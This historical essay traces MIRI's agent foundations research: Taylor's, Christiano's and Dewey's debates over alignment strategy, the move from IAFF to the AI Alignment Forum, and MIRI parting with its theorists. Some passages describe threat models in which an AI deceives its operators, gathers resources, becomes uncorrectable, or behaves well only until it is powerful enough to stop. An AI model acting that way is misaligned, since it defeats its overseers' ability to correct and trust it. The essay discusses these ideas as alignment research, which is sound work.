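Soares defended the same order of work that June. When someone asked how MIRI could make its research relevant without a working general AI to test it on, he compared the institute to Andrei Kolmogorov, who put probability theory on a firm mathematical basis. He argued that asking Kolmogorov how he planned to raise the "probability" that people would use his theory would have been premature, because Kolmogorov was still working out what the word meant. Soares said that even with unlimited computing power he could not write a program that reliably made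 as much diamond as possible.

The comparison also supports the critic's side, since people had calculated odds successfully for centuries before Kolmogorov. Dai worried more directly that mainstream researchers might reach advanced AI by trial and error and make MIRI's work irrelevant, or that the work might help someone build a dangerous system. Soares conceded that a good theory of logical uncertainty would probably bring advanced AI closer. He still preferred ten years of building on solid foundations to twenty years with 19 spent on improvised methods and one on patches.

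### Taylor's statement of MIRI's case

By 2016 MIRI was working on both sides of the question. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) proposed eight areas of research on keeping learning systems aligned with their operators as the systems become more capable. MIRI reported that it made less progress in the agenda's first year than it had expected. According to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, the agenda ended when Taylor and LaVictoire left the institute.

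While leading the new agenda, Taylor also tried to explain the old one in two forum posts, which MIRI announced in its *February 2017 newsletter* (2017). The first discussed MIRI's disagreement with Christiano, and the second gave the reasons for MIRI's work on "highly reliable agent design". This term covered decision theory, logical uncertainty and related subjects, but not corrigibility or the learning of human values.

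The later post starts from a distinction between reasoning that designers understand and reasoning that a system learns for itself. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo searches through possible moves and improves by playing against itself, and its designers understand both methods. They don't know in the same detail how its neural network judges a position. Taylor's version of MIRI's argument runs as follows:

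1. The first AI systems powerful enough to change the course of history will be very good at choosing actions by predicting their consequences.
2. If AI develops as it seems likely to, designers will not know how to build this ability in directly.
3. The systems will therefore acquire it in learned parts that the designers don't understand.
4. Reasoning that arises this way will probably serve some arbitrary goal that conflicts with human interests.
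5. The likely result is a catastrophe.

MIRI hoped to avoid this by discovering the principles of good reasoning first, so that designers could build them in explicitly. Taylor described three other possibilities. People could do the planning and use AI only as a tool, though this might be much less effective. The methods designers understand might stay in control without special effort, as they had in AlphaGo. Or researchers could find ways to align a system whose reasoning they did not understand, which was Christiano's aim.

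Taylor did not present the argument as complete. Even a system with transparent reasoning would need the right goal, and nobody had clearly shown that decision theory and MIRI's other topics were the best way to study good reasoning. Taylor thought the choice rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for.

Soares objected to one part of this account, Taylor's suggestion that good reasoning has a simple core that any highly capable AI must contain. He found this plausible but did not rely on it. He thought developers could build dangerously capable AI without understanding good reasoning at all, and said he would be less worried if they needed that understanding first.

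One commenter agreed that learned reasoning would overtake designed reasoning, but gave a different reason, that it would improve itself quickly. The resulting system might be "a pile of hacks" with no simple description. In that case, MIRI's theory might be correct and still not describe the system people needed to understand.

### The disagreement with Christiano

Taylor's earlier post begins with the views the two sides shared: that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and deceive its operators, and that patching individual faults would not remove their causes.

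MIRI's researchers concluded that people had to understand intelligence before building it. A neural network trained to predict mathematical results, for example, may predict them well without explaining how to reason under logical uncertainty. The part the researchers don't understand is then inside the network, still unexplained. They preferred methods like minimax, a rule for games that assumes each player will make its best move. A person can follow every step and see why minimax recommends a move.

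Christiano wanted to take whatever methods other researchers were using and find a way to make the results safe with little overhead. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and could not expect to invent better AI than everyone else. If some method could not be made safe, he wanted a clear demonstration of why, which might persuade its developers to treat it with care.

His approach relied on people supervising AI systems that do far more work than a person can check. A person might examine only a few decisions but, with help from other AI systems, spend a day on one that took the AI a second. As a rough illustration, Taylor wrote that an amount of labour *X* might be enough to supervise *X*^(3/2). By that formula, 100 hours of human work would cover 1,000 hours of work by the AI.

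Dai was more pessimistic than either side. He thought an aligned system would be more complicated than an unaligned one, and so would take more resources to design, maintain and protect. Christiano replied that it would certainly need some extra resources, but that the increase could as easily be 0.1% as 1,000%. He admitted that one problem might make his most ambitious goal impossible. He did not know how to make an aligned system that worked as efficiently as an AI that models how people rate translations and then searches for the one they would rate highest.

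Another participant rejected the choice between principled and messy systems, arguing that what matters is whether people can prove something about the system, or at least state a precise conjecture with strong evidence. Christiano thought a less formal argument could sometimes be enough. If a system were intelligent only because it imitated intelligent people, there might be no reason to expect it to turn against its operators. The other participant replied that such a system would be merely human, not superintelligent. Greatly sped-up emulations of human brains might deal with the risk from AI, but that was not what people usually meant by aligning AI. A system that learned to imitate people might also subtly distort their values, and someone untrustworthy could misuse the technology.

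Taylor came to agree that "messy" and "principled" did not describe the real disagreement, and guessed that it was about whether to adapt other people's algorithms or design new ones. The summary of a later AI Impacts interview, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, still describes many of his disagreements with MIRI as messy and imprecise.

### Dewey's assessment for Open Philanthropy

The Open Philanthropy Project had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. Dewey, who led the funder's work on technical AI safety, explained and quantified those reservations in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), which was online by early July.

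Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write out detailed versions of MIRI's case, but he found a simple version more convincing. In that version, an advanced AI may become impossible to correct once it is capable enough. Designers who lack a satisfactory account of how it should reason will probably make many mistakes, and even a small one could be disastrous.

He agreed that some mistakes would be catastrophic and that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfactory. He mainly doubted that MIRI's theory would apply to the AI that people actually built, and put the chance that it would at about 25%. He knew of no case where researchers had used a complete theory of this kind to predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. The theory might also take too many resources to approximate, or describe a neural network without giving any insight into how it worked.

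The opinions of other researchers made Dewey more doubtful. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's advisers had reviewed five of MIRI's papers and generally saw little potential in them for reducing risks from AI. Dewey considered whether MIRI's unusual style and position outside academia had put them off. He believed this had happened in philosophy, where few philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, though it seemed to him a real advance. But the reviewers had described the papers accurately and praised some of the results, so he did not think style explained their verdict.

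Dewey estimated that if MIRI completed its theory and others did little alignment research, there was about a 20% chance that the theory would significantly help people build safe AI. He lowered this to 10% because he expected other research to succeed without the theory.

Dewey's alternative, based largely on Christiano's writing, was to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A rough understanding of human values would be enough for the system to know that people don't want it to kill them and that it should ask when unsure. Dewey also expected some serious faults to show up in earlier, weaker systems, while there was still time to learn from them. He accepted that this would not work for an AI that behaved well only until it was powerful enough to stop doing so.

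Soares replied that Dewey's summary of MIRI's case was decent but made it sound too much as if any small error would be fatal. He said a serious flaw would most likely produce a system that didn't work, or one so obviously misaligned that nobody would use it. He was worried about early design choices that are hard to undo. For example, programmers in the 1970s chose to mark the end of text in C with a special character instead of recording its length, and this was still causing security faults decades later. He thought AIXI had had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He considered Bayesian probability and Claude Shannon's work on information better examples of useful theory.

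Dai suspected that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because it had received perhaps a tenth as much public discussion. Christiano thought his approach was easier to criticise because it was more concrete, and that MIRI would eventually face many of the same problems. He thought solving agent foundations would also solve a central part of his own programme, but not the other way round.

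Dewey still wanted to fund some of MIRI's work, because a 10% chance of a major benefit was valuable and few others would pay for it. He thought the institute was already about the right size. He preferred to expand research that would draw more machine learning experts into the field, and MIRI's theory had not attracted many.

### What happened to the predictions

Machine learning advanced much further without a theory of good reasoning than some of MIRI's supporters had expected. In *What just happened?*, a series of essays on the history of alignment research, Richard Ngo (2026) writes that AI has come much closer to human-level generality, but that researchers have learned nothing fundamentally new about intelligence from this progress. This is a concession, because Ngo now works on agent foundations. It supports Dewey's doubt that MIRI's formalisms would describe the first advanced systems,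 and the 2015 critic's warning that developers would not wait for them.

It also fits the first half of Taylor's argument, that capable reasoning would develop in parts of a system that its designers didn't understand. The evidence is mixed on whether such reasoning brings dangerous goals with it. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' specifications. This is closer to what Dewey expected than to step 4 of Taylor's argument. But it also warns that alignment is not improving fast enough to match the rising stakes. Good behaviour in present systems also can't rule out the delayed failure that both sides feared.

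Ngo thinks Dewey gave too much weight to the opinions of AI researchers who did not yet take the danger seriously. He also argues that people who worked on aligning existing methods helped leading companies make AI more powerful, a downside that Dewey did not consider. MIRI's theorists avoided much of this, but they did not finish the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares came to feel that their own alignment research had failed, and MIRI changed its strategy in 2024.

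Some early contributors no longer claim the research has much practical use. One of them, who had the idea behind the main result on cooperating programs, wrote in 2026 that agent foundations has little connection to the AI now in development and is "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy.

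## Researchers return to LessWrong and a new forum is built, 2017 to October 2018

MIRI had set up IAFF partly because LessWrong was a poor place for technical work. In 2018 many IAFF contributors were posting on LessWrong again. LessWrong now had new software and full-time staff, while IAFF had become hard to maintain. The team that rebuilt LessWrong then built the AI Alignment Forum to replace IAFF.

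### LessWrong reopens

LessWrong had been in decline since about 2013, when Yudkowsky turned mainly to writing fiction and the essayist Scott Alexander started a separate blog. By 2015, activity was a fraction of its peak, according to the EA Forum's wiki. Alexander thought part of the trouble was that Yudkowsky had made decision theory, metaphysics and self-help seem like parts of one philosophy. When other people wrote about these subjects, he thought, readers wondered why they were looking at a bulletin board full of topics that didn't interest them.

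A small team rebuilt LessWrong with $80,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism and $10,000 from Eric Rogstad, who also helped with the software. According to *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20*, Oliver Habryka did most of the work in 2017, and anyone could create an account on the test site from 20 September. Users with more than 1,000 karma (points from other users' votes) then decided whether to adopt the new site or, probably, turn LessWrong into an archive. *LW migration announcement* reports that 102 of the 376 eligible users voted to move and 15 to archive, and that the switch began on 22 March 2018.

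Habryka's plan for the site drew on Anna Salamon's argument that people working on a very hard problem need a single conversation in one place, where they can reply to one another and assume that everyone has read the same essays. Habryka added that good discussions on Facebook were forgotten within a week, so nobody could build on them. IAFF had a permanent archive, but it was a second site to check, and many of its posts got few replies.

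### Kosoy's two objections

Vanessa Kosoy wrote on IAFF in 2018 that many or even most researchers seemed to have started posting on LessWrong instead, which troubled her for two reasons.

She had hoped that IAFF would eventually attract everyone working on AI alignment, not only the people around MIRI. She thought moving to LessWrong would work against this, but she was willing to go along with it if everyone else disagreed with her.

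Kosoy's more urgent objection was that LessWrong had no way to show only the posts about alignment. She caught up on other people's research during occasional breaks from her own, and on LessWrong that now meant searching through a long list of posts on other subjects. She asked for a filter very soon, or else for people to keep posting links on IAFF.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, wrote a newsletter that linked to every alignment post on LessWrong and nearly everything on IAFF. But it could be up to two weeks late, and Shah agreed that it wasn't a great solution. Another participant had come to favor having "the whole party" on LessWrong, so that people from different backgrounds would come across each other's interests. This participant still missed the old LessWrong's tags, which sorted posts by subject.

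One author said they were part of the problem because they had never posted or linked anything on IAFF. They had thought it was for work in the style of "pages of equations", which they could not yet produce. They promised to start posting links.

IAFF's rules had allowed half-formalised work since 2015, but to alignment researchers who wanted to share their work, the site still looked like a place for equations. Those whose approach differed from MIRI's had little reason to go there. So Kosoy's hope of gathering the whole field on IAFF was far from met even before anyone left for LessWrong.

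### A successor on LessWrong's software

Kosoy soon got her filter, but on a different site. Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team announced a test version of the Alignment Forum on 10 July 2018, the date given in EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. By then, the LessWrong and IAFF teams had discussed for several months whether to build a new forum on LessWrong's code.

Arnold gave three reasons for replacing IAFF: parts of its design made it difficult to maintain, it was hard to bring new researchers into it, and it was tied to agent foundations, which Arnold described as one paradigm among several. As AI changed, it seemed important for people working in the other paradigms to be able to talk to each other.

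The first two reasons are consistent with IAFF's rough software and how little time its makers had for programming. The third was a change of purpose, since MIRI had deliberately kept the site narrow in 2015.

LessWrong had a large readership and staff to maintain its code, but Arnold thought that alignment researchers had some needs that only a "semi-private" forum could meet. The new site was meant to give them such a forum without cutting them off from LessWrong's readers.

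So many posts appeared on the first day that one reader asked whether this was the normal volume. The volume was unusual because participants in MIRI's summer fellows programme had spent the day writing up their ideas. The organisers had expected far fewer to finish, since a similar exercise the year before had produced about two posts. Several readers complained that they couldn't digest so much at once, and one pointed out that the authors would have had more discussion and encouragement if the posts had come out over several days.

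### How a post moves between the two sites

The new forum was a second view of LessWrong's database with its own list of members. In the version that launched in October, it worked like this:

1. A member posts on the Alignment Forum, and the same post appears on LessWrong.
2. Anyone with a LessWrong account can comment on it there. The Alignment Forum shows only comments by members and comments that members have promoted. Whatever members write on the forum also appears on LessWrong.
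3. A member who finds a good post or comment by an outsider on LessWrong can promote it to the Alignment Forum. In the July version, only an administrator could promote a comment.
4. The outsider keeps control of the promoted work and can reply directly to members who comment on it. The outsider can also vote on the Alignment Forum from then on, but still can't post there freely.
5. If members often promote someone's work and give it enough votes, the software recommends that person to the moderators as a possible member.

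The Alignment Forum displays only the karma from its own voters. LessWrong displays a main score that combines karma from both sites and, beside it, a smaller score for the Alignment Forum. Arnold's reason for having a separate Alignment Forum score was that it would better reflect what technical researchers thought of a post.

The student from the spring of 2015, with a proof about Newcomb's problem to share, would have had a different experience in 2018:

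| | IAFF, spring 2015 | Alignment Forum, October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can post directly | Members | Members |
| Who can see an outsider's work at first | Members and the outsider | Everyone, on LessWrong |
| How it reaches the forum's public pages | Two members Like it | A member promotes it |
| What happens to the outsider's replies | Each needs two Likes of its own | Replies to comments on promoted work appear directly |
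| Who votes | Members | Members, and outsiders with promoted work |
| Who admits new members | Administrators, after a few good original links | Moderators, with candidates suggested by the software |

Under the new system, strangers could read the student's proof and criticise it on LessWrong the same day, whether or not it reached the forum. The student could also write the proof directly on the site instead of submitting a link.

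Members still decided what appeared on the Alignment Forum, so its readers were as well protected from weak work as IAFF's had been. But one post could now have two discussions, so a visitor to the Alignment Forum might see comments by specialists and miss a sound objection that an outsider had made on LessWrong.

In July, a tester asked whether a reply on LessWrong would reach the author's inbox, or whether people should expect authors to ignore it. Arnold answered that the team was still working this out, and that it would depend on the number and quality of such comments. A colleague added that authors on the new forum had asked for an easier way to find these comments. Another user expected most authors to read LessWrong anyway, because the two communities overlapped so much.

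### Status marks and broken formulas

Not everyone on LessWrong liked having a members' forum inside the site, where Alignment Forum posts and scores carried the Greek letter omega. One user hated the "even more explicit status stratification" and asked the team to at least hide it from people who had not been chosen. The user saw some appeal in LessWrong becoming a collection of special-purpose sections, but had no interest in contributing to the alignment posts and wanted a way to hide them.

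Another user went further and suggested letting everyone invent their own scoring system and filter LessWrong by any list of people. The Alignment Forum would be just one such list, and nobody would have an official rank. The team did not adopt this, and LessWrong still displayed both scores at the launch. But GreaterWrong added a page that shows only Alignment Forum posts, which Kosoy had wanted.

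The forum's mathematicians had a more basic complaint. IAFF had stored each article, LaTeX formulas included, as plain text. An author could write a long proof in a separate program, paste it in with little extra work, and later reuse parts of it in a paper. The new site's editor treated each formula as a separate object, and a former IAFF author found one fault after another:

- An object that held only macros, which are an author's own abbreviations for longer formulas, became invisible and could not be edited again.
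- If the author copied a formula and changed the copy, the original sometimes changed too, but only after the author saved the post. This "made me doubt my sanity for a moment", the author wrote.
- The author could not place the cursor after a formula at the end of a paragraph, or search for anything inside a formula.
- Copying a passage of text turned its formulas into useless characters.

Habryka had never run into the problem with copied formulas and warned that it might be hard to fix, because the formulas relied on third-party software. Users could work around the problem with copied passages by copying two whole blocks of text and then deleting one. The author had also asked for a separate header for macros. Habryka was reluctant to add one to LessWrong, where most posts contain no mathematics, but was willing to add it to the AI Alignment Forum.

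The lasting solution was to let authors write in plain text again, an option they had to turn on in their settings. Habryka first said this would take a few weeks, and it was working by the launch in October.

These were ordinary faults in a test version, and the team quickly dealt with the worst of them. Still, they show what IAFF's existing authors lost in the move. Their old site was crude, but its makers had designed it for people who write proofs, and such people were a small minority of the users of LessWrong's software.

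### The launch on 29 October 2018

The Alignment Forum opened officially on 29 October 2018. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, a guest post on MIRI's blog, Habryka wrote that a main goal was to make it easier for new people to start technical alignment research, and advised them to begin by commenting on LessWrong. The new forum would also replace IAFF, which the team planned to close over the following weeks after copying its posts.

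The team published a list of questions and answers the same day. They put the number of people working in the field at 50 to 100 and argued that no existing site could host a discussion among them. OpenAI and DeepMind had blogs, and Paul Christiano had a site. On the sites that did allow discussion, it was unclear how much knowledge writers could assume.

The forum had about 50 to 100 members at its launch, and the team expected that number to grow slowly. The members worked at MIRI, CHAI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and elsewhere, or collaborated with people who did. The team planned to appoint one moderator each from MIRI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind who could invite new members, because it thought people in the field could judge candidates better than the site's designers could. It was talking to researchers at all four organisations but had not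 yet confirmed any moderators.

Habryka, Arnold, Ben Pace and Jim Babcock developed the new forum. They thanked the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the EA Grants programme, Nick Beckstead, Matt Wage and Rogstad for their support. MIRI had built and run IAFF itself, so the move was also a change of ownership. Another team controlled the new site, and MIRI would have one of its four or more moderators.

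During the test period the team had asked everyone it invited what they wanted to read, and 34 people answered. They imagined seeing one post a day and rated how often they would like each kind to come up. A score of 1 meant once a year, 2 meant every three or four months, 3 every month or two, 4 every week or two, and 5 a third of all posts. The average scores were:

| Kind of post | Average score |
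|---|---|
| New theory, of the kind MIRI or CHAI produces | 4.4 |
| New machine learning research on alignment | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of research methods and assumptions | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations of earlier research | 3.7 |
| Formal work with a doubtful connection to alignment | 3.5 |
| Informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
| Interesting technical ideas unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |
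| Forecasts about AI with no special relevance to alignment | 2.2 |

Theory scored highest in the survey, with machine learning close behind and both above 4. IAFF had welcomed theory but accepted machine learning only with conditions. The survey covered only people the team had chosen to invite, so it provides little evidence of what a wider group of researchers wanted. Still, the result suggests that theorists who moved to the new site could expect to find readers there.

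The survey also asked whether the link with LessWrong would make people contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6, where 3 meant no difference. The average was 3.7 and the median 3. Only one person answered below 3, meaning they expected to contribute less, but anyone the link had put off entirely would probably not have been on the list.

Together the 34 expected to write about one post and three comments a day. The site's later *Welcome & FAQ!* counts about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments in nearly three years, or roughly two posts and nine comments a day. Several hundred people had contributed by then, but the forum still had only 50 to 100 members. Most contributors must therefore have been outsiders whose work members had promoted or moderators had approved, and IAFF had never brought in outsiders on that scale.

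### Who became a member after the launch

The official way to join was less clear than the way to get a post promoted. The forum's website had a short application form, but the team rarely acted on it. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a newly approved member asked why they had been accepted, because others wanted to know what it took. An administrator replied that they had gone through a pile of old applications before a writing day for MIRI's summer fellows and approved three or four. People usually got in by writing LessWrong comments that earned promotion, by doing alignment work the administrator already knew and liked, or by attending an event whose participants the team wanted as members.

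In 2021, a researcher who had spent months seeking membership described the process in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The researcher and Owen Shen had written a long review of work on interpretable machine learning, which tries to explain how trained systems reach their outputs. The review had appeared on the Alignment Forum, but the team had refused the researcher membership. The researcher had asked through an intermediary and waited a long time for an answer, and worried that the forum would look like an old boys' club.

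The administrator who replied accepted some blame for the delay. They said the application form was really a way to send the team information, and that nobody answered the submissions. Any member could put other people's work on the forum, so a member's role was closer to a journal editor's than to an author's. The team had considered the researcher and decided they did not yet meet the standard, but the administrator conceded the team might have a blind spot about interpretability.

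They disagreed about whether the forum was closed. The researcher had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference, and discuss it there, than to get a post onto the forum. An outsider could only post on LessWrong and hope that a member noticed. The administrator answered that journals usually have no place for readers' comments, and that anyone who comments on LessWrong can get a reply. For someone outside academia, getting to a conference and making connections there was much harder.

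Each was right about a different kind of outsider. Graduate students in computer science already had conferences, and the forum offered them one more audience, with a barrier to entry that nobody had explained. LessWrong let people with no university reach well-known researchers in a way that conferences did not.

The researcher suggested trial memberships. The team had considered and rejected these before the launch, because losing membership after a trial would feel worse than never having had it. The administrator estimated that explaining every rejection would have taken two or three full-time staff. Running the forum separately from LessWrong would also have needed more people than the team had, and might have left it with too few active users.

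In August 2021 the team adopted a compromise that the administrator had proposed. Non-members could submit posts and comments on the Alignment Forum itself and would get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection. Submissions appeared on LessWrong immediately, so an author who had spent dozens of hours on a post would still have some readers even if the forum rejected it.

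Promoting posts without the author's request also caused problems. A LessWrong user who was not an Alignment Forum member found that members had promoted some of the user's writing but left out pieces the user thought more suitable. Visitors to the user's Alignment Forum profile would get a misleading idea of their work. The user asked for an explanation of how members chose posts or some control over the choice. If neither was possible, they wanted the team to remove all their writing from the forum.

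### What the wider scope brought in and pushed aside

The team opened the forum with sequences of introductory posts from different parts of the field. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski wrote *Embedded Agency* for MIRI, and Shah compiled a sequence on how machines might learn human values. By 2021 the site also recommended a sequence by Christiano, whose approach MIRI's researchers had disputed at length the year before the forum launched. Newcomers could now compare these research programmes in one place, and the researchers could answer one another in the comments. Some of this debate had appeared on IAFF, but mostly from MIRI's side.

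The new forum allowed a much wider range of subjects than IAFF had. Researchers could post anything they would bring up with a colleague or at a workshop. A lack of equations, which had kept one author away from IAFF, would not have been a reason to avoid the new forum.

Work on agent foundations continued. MIRI's *October 2018 Newsletter* (2018) lists six new posts on the forum. One, *EDT Solves 5-and-10 With Conditional Oracles*, is about the choice between two banknotes, a problem IAFF's authors had worked on since IAFF's first winter. Another, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, is about a different problem.

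But these posts now competed for attention with posts on subjects that more people could follow. In 2021 the site's FAQ gave three examples of its most popular posts. One was the first part of *Embedded Agency*, which explains the problems in words and drawings. The others were *What failure looks like*, on how AI might lead to disaster, and *Are we in an AI overhang?*, on how soon companies might build much larger systems. None of the three is a mathematical paper of the kind that had filled IAFF, and the last is close to the forecasting that the invited researchers had rated lowest in 2018.

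The theorists' work did not suit every newcomer either. One reader who became interested in alignment in late 2021 took the FAQ's advice literally and began with the illustrated *Embedded Agency* because it was first on the list. They found it a confusing introduction, though they later came to appreciate it, and did not realise for some time how much else there was to read.

Academics sent to LessWrong had been bewildered by it, a problem IAFF avoided by staying separate from the site. The new forum brought the problem back. In 2021 the researcher who had been refused membership expected colleagues to react the same way when told that there was an excellent forum on AI safety, that they couldn't post on it, and that they would have to get in through a website about rationality.

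## The import of the old posts and what became of them, 2018 to 2026

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF) was still online when the Alignment Forum opened on 29 October 2018. In that day's announcement, Habryka wrote that the LessWrong team planned to shut IAFF down "over the coming weeks". The team had worked with MIRI to copy everything to the new site and forward each old address to the matching page. Habryka added that contributors should already have received an email about their posts. IAFF was nearly four years old, and he wrote that MIRI had maintained it for the past two years.

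No known record gives the day the old site went offline, but the posts seem to have moved all at once. Fallenstein's "Exploiting EDT", the argument against evidential decision theory, was item 32 on IAFF. Its Alignment Forum address contains the identifier 5bd75cc58225bf0670374e7d, which has the form that MongoDB, a common database program, gives to new records. The first eight characters of such an identifier give its creation time in base 16, as seconds since the start of 1970. Here they come to 1,540,840,645 seconds, or 19:17 UTC on 29 October 2018, just after noon in California.

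Other imported posts have identifiers that start with the same eight characters, so the software apparently created them all in the same second. The team did not announce this, but if this inference is right, it copied the posts on launch day, while the old site was still running. Anything members wrote on IAFF after that would have needed a second import, and it is unclear whether there was one.

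### Forwarding the old links

IAFF's addresses used short item numbers, while the Alignment Forum uses long identifiers, so forwarding takes two steps. For example, the old address for item 32 first sends the reader to an "item 32" address on the Alignment Forum. The Alignment Forum then has to look up which of its posts had that number on IAFF.

Some time after the move, the second step of the forwarding stopped working. Vivek Hebbar, a LessWrong user, complained that dead IAFF links had left broken references in many posts about decision theory. A member of the LessWrong team, who had set up the forwarding a while before, was surprised and guessed that something had broken in the previous few months. Another user found the fault by trying item 32. The old address still led to the Alignment Forum, which then tried to load a page called "item 32" that did not exist.

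The links worked again by 14 October, including those to individual comments. The user who reported the repair did not give the year.

The posts had never disappeared, and a reader who knew a post's title could have searched for it. But many older discussions link to an IAFF post with a word like "here" and don't give its title or author. People can correct a link on a web page, but not one printed in a paper. All of these references now depend on someone keeping the old domain name registered and the lookup working.

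An IAFF post now has at least two addresses, one on the Alignment Forum and one on LessWrong, which makes citing it slightly more complicated. Both differ from the post's original address. When a comment on LessWrong contains a link to the Alignment Forum, LessWrong replaces it with a link to its own copy of the same page.

### What survived the move

The import preserved the posts' text and at least much of the discussion below them. In the imported version of "Exploiting EDT", Fallenstein describes a way to get evidential agents "to pay you for managing the news for them". Fallenstein explains in a comment that the post used to say "money-pump" instead. A reader had understood the example better after they stopped thinking of it as a money pump, a scheme that can take money from an agent over and over.

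Some comments contain mathematics and references that the posts lack. A comment under Fallenstein's *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, a post about agents that act on proofs, explains why axioms about consistency are enough for these agents. The explanation uses a theorem that the commenter knew only from an unpublished draft. A further note reports that the theorem is "in fact shown in Boolos", referring to George Boolos, a logician who wrote a textbook on provability logic.

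In another imported post, Demski looks for a case that causal decision theory handles correctly and evidential decision theory does not, even in an updateless form. Some robots value smoking at +10 and others at −1, but no robot knows which kind it is. A hunter destroys every robot that likes smoking, and every robot values its own destruction at −100. If the robots that smoked were mainly those that liked it, an evidential robot would take its own smoking as a sign that it was about to be destroyed. It would therefore hardly ever smoke, although smoking does not affect which robots the hunter destroys.

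A commenter changed the payoffs so that causal theory seemed to fail instead. Demski then suggested a rule meant to handle both cases by comparing each action only with its alternative. The commenter found a mistake in Demski's calculation, and Demski agreed that the rule achieved less than he had thought. Someone else argued that causal theory was right about the changed case. This exchange took place in the comments, so importing only the posts would have lost both the proposal and the reason it failed.

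The comments also show what members expected of one another. In one, a commenter replies to an author who had used "logical expectations" without defining them. The commenter recommends small models in which every part of the mathematics is specified, because then the author can prove what an agent would do, or write a program to find out, and someone else can check the result and point out if it isn't true as stated.

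Formulas have survived less well, at least in plain-text copies of the pages. In a comment shown with *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, the commenter considers *N* possible actions and a separate problem for each one. Each problem rewards an agent only if a strengthened form of Peano arithmetic proves that the agent takes that problem's action. The commenter believes that one decision theory can win all of these problems if and only if a condition holds, but in plain text the condition is missing and the sentence breaks off.

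The formulas probably go missing when a program extracts the text from the page, not during the import. In the comment that cites Boolos, the formula ¬□n⊥ survives while others nearby are missing, perhaps because the writer typed that one in ordinary characters. People who read the pages in a browser may never notice the loss. But search engines and language models often work from extracted text, which in a mathematical archive can lack the most important part of a sentence. Posts written mainly in words, such as Fallenstein's *Third-person counterfactuals*, are much less affected.

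The posts' dates are useful but not always reliable. The software kept dates from 2014 onwards instead of giving every post the import date. But MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) shows that the date on LaVictoire's opening post is several days too late. Either an import error or a later edit could explain this. It is therefore safer to establish the order of two results from the posts' references to each other or from MIRI's announcements at the time.

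It is also unclear what happened to IAFF members' Likes. Habryka promised in his announcement to bring over the content but did not mention the Likes. Either way, a post's current karma is a poor guide to what IAFF's members thought of it, because users of the new sites have been able to vote on it since 2018.

Some of the old posts make little sense on the new site. *Welcome, new contributors!* still says "we're opening up this forum" and refers readers to a "How to Contribute" page for details. LaVictoire's digest of the work on updateless decision theory still offers a recap of the posts "on this forum". In both posts, "this forum" means IAFF, but they now appear on a site with different owners, a broader subject and different rules for joining.

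During the new software's test period in 2018, the team deliberately gave authors no way to delete a comment, because deletion would have left replies without the comment they answered. Authors could still erase a comment's text by editing it, and could turn a published post back into a private draft, so the archive's completeness depends partly on them.

Newcomers are unlikely to come across most of the old IAFF posts by chance. None of the first six entries on LessWrong's list of posts tagged "agent foundations" comes from IAFF. The six include the full text of *Embedded Agency* and John Wentworth's 2022 essay *Why Agent Foundations?*, which has 317 points and 60 comments.

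### The import of Arbital

In 2025 the LessWrong team again worked with MIRI to move an old site's public content, this time from Arbital, which hosted explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. Yudkowsky had written many of its pages on alignment. Its developers had stopped work in 2017, and by the 2020s the site was slow and often failed to load.

IAFF's posts remained posts, each with an author, a date and a discussion, while Arbital's pages became part of LessWrong's wiki, where other people can revise them. Revision suits an explanation of Bayes' theorem, which should improve over time, but it would suit IAFF's posts less well because they are valuable partly as a record of who had proved or conjectured what, and when.

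Arbital's move was also more urgent than IAFF's, because Arbital was close to unusable when the team rescued it. IAFF still had active members in 2018, and its contents moved because the discussion was moving to the AI Alignment Forum.

### MIRI and its theorists part ways

MIRI gave up the forum in 2018 but continued to employ people to do agent foundations research until 2024. That year it turned mainly to arguing for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI and parted with the team.

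MIRI's leaders had considered having the team change its focus or become an independent group under MIRI's legal sponsorship with its own restricted funds, as AI Impacts had done. They decided that "parting ways made the most sense".

On LessWrong, one reader found this hard to reconcile with the new strategy. A halt is useful because it gives people time to do something, the reader argued, and MIRI's leaders believed that somebody had to solve the alignment problem eventually. The reader asked why they would not at least sponsor the work, and how "Garrabrant, Demski, et al. are going to eat". Another commenter said the value of a delay is its length multiplied by the rate of progress on alignment during it, so a year's delay achieves little if nobody does useful research in that year.

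Someone replying for MIRI said that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and might sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope for agent foundations in particular to keep paying for it. The same person thought the world was better off with the field than without it.

Others came to see advantages in the split. One supporter of the research had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that the theory might be critical and should be ready in case AI systems could soon help develop it. The supporter decided not to publish the letter after talking to the team. An independent group could set its own agenda, control its own budget, and avoid working inside an organisation that had lost confidence in it. Another reader thought separation would let MIRI take more controversial political positions and let the researchers seek money from people who disagreed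 with those positions.

These advantages depended on the researchers finding somewhere else to work, and at first they had no organisation to go to. The former team had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda. Some of its friends thought it shouldn't try to, and wanted an umbrella organisation to support individual researchers. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied for grants on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received relatively little. For some time afterwards, people still applied for money individually.

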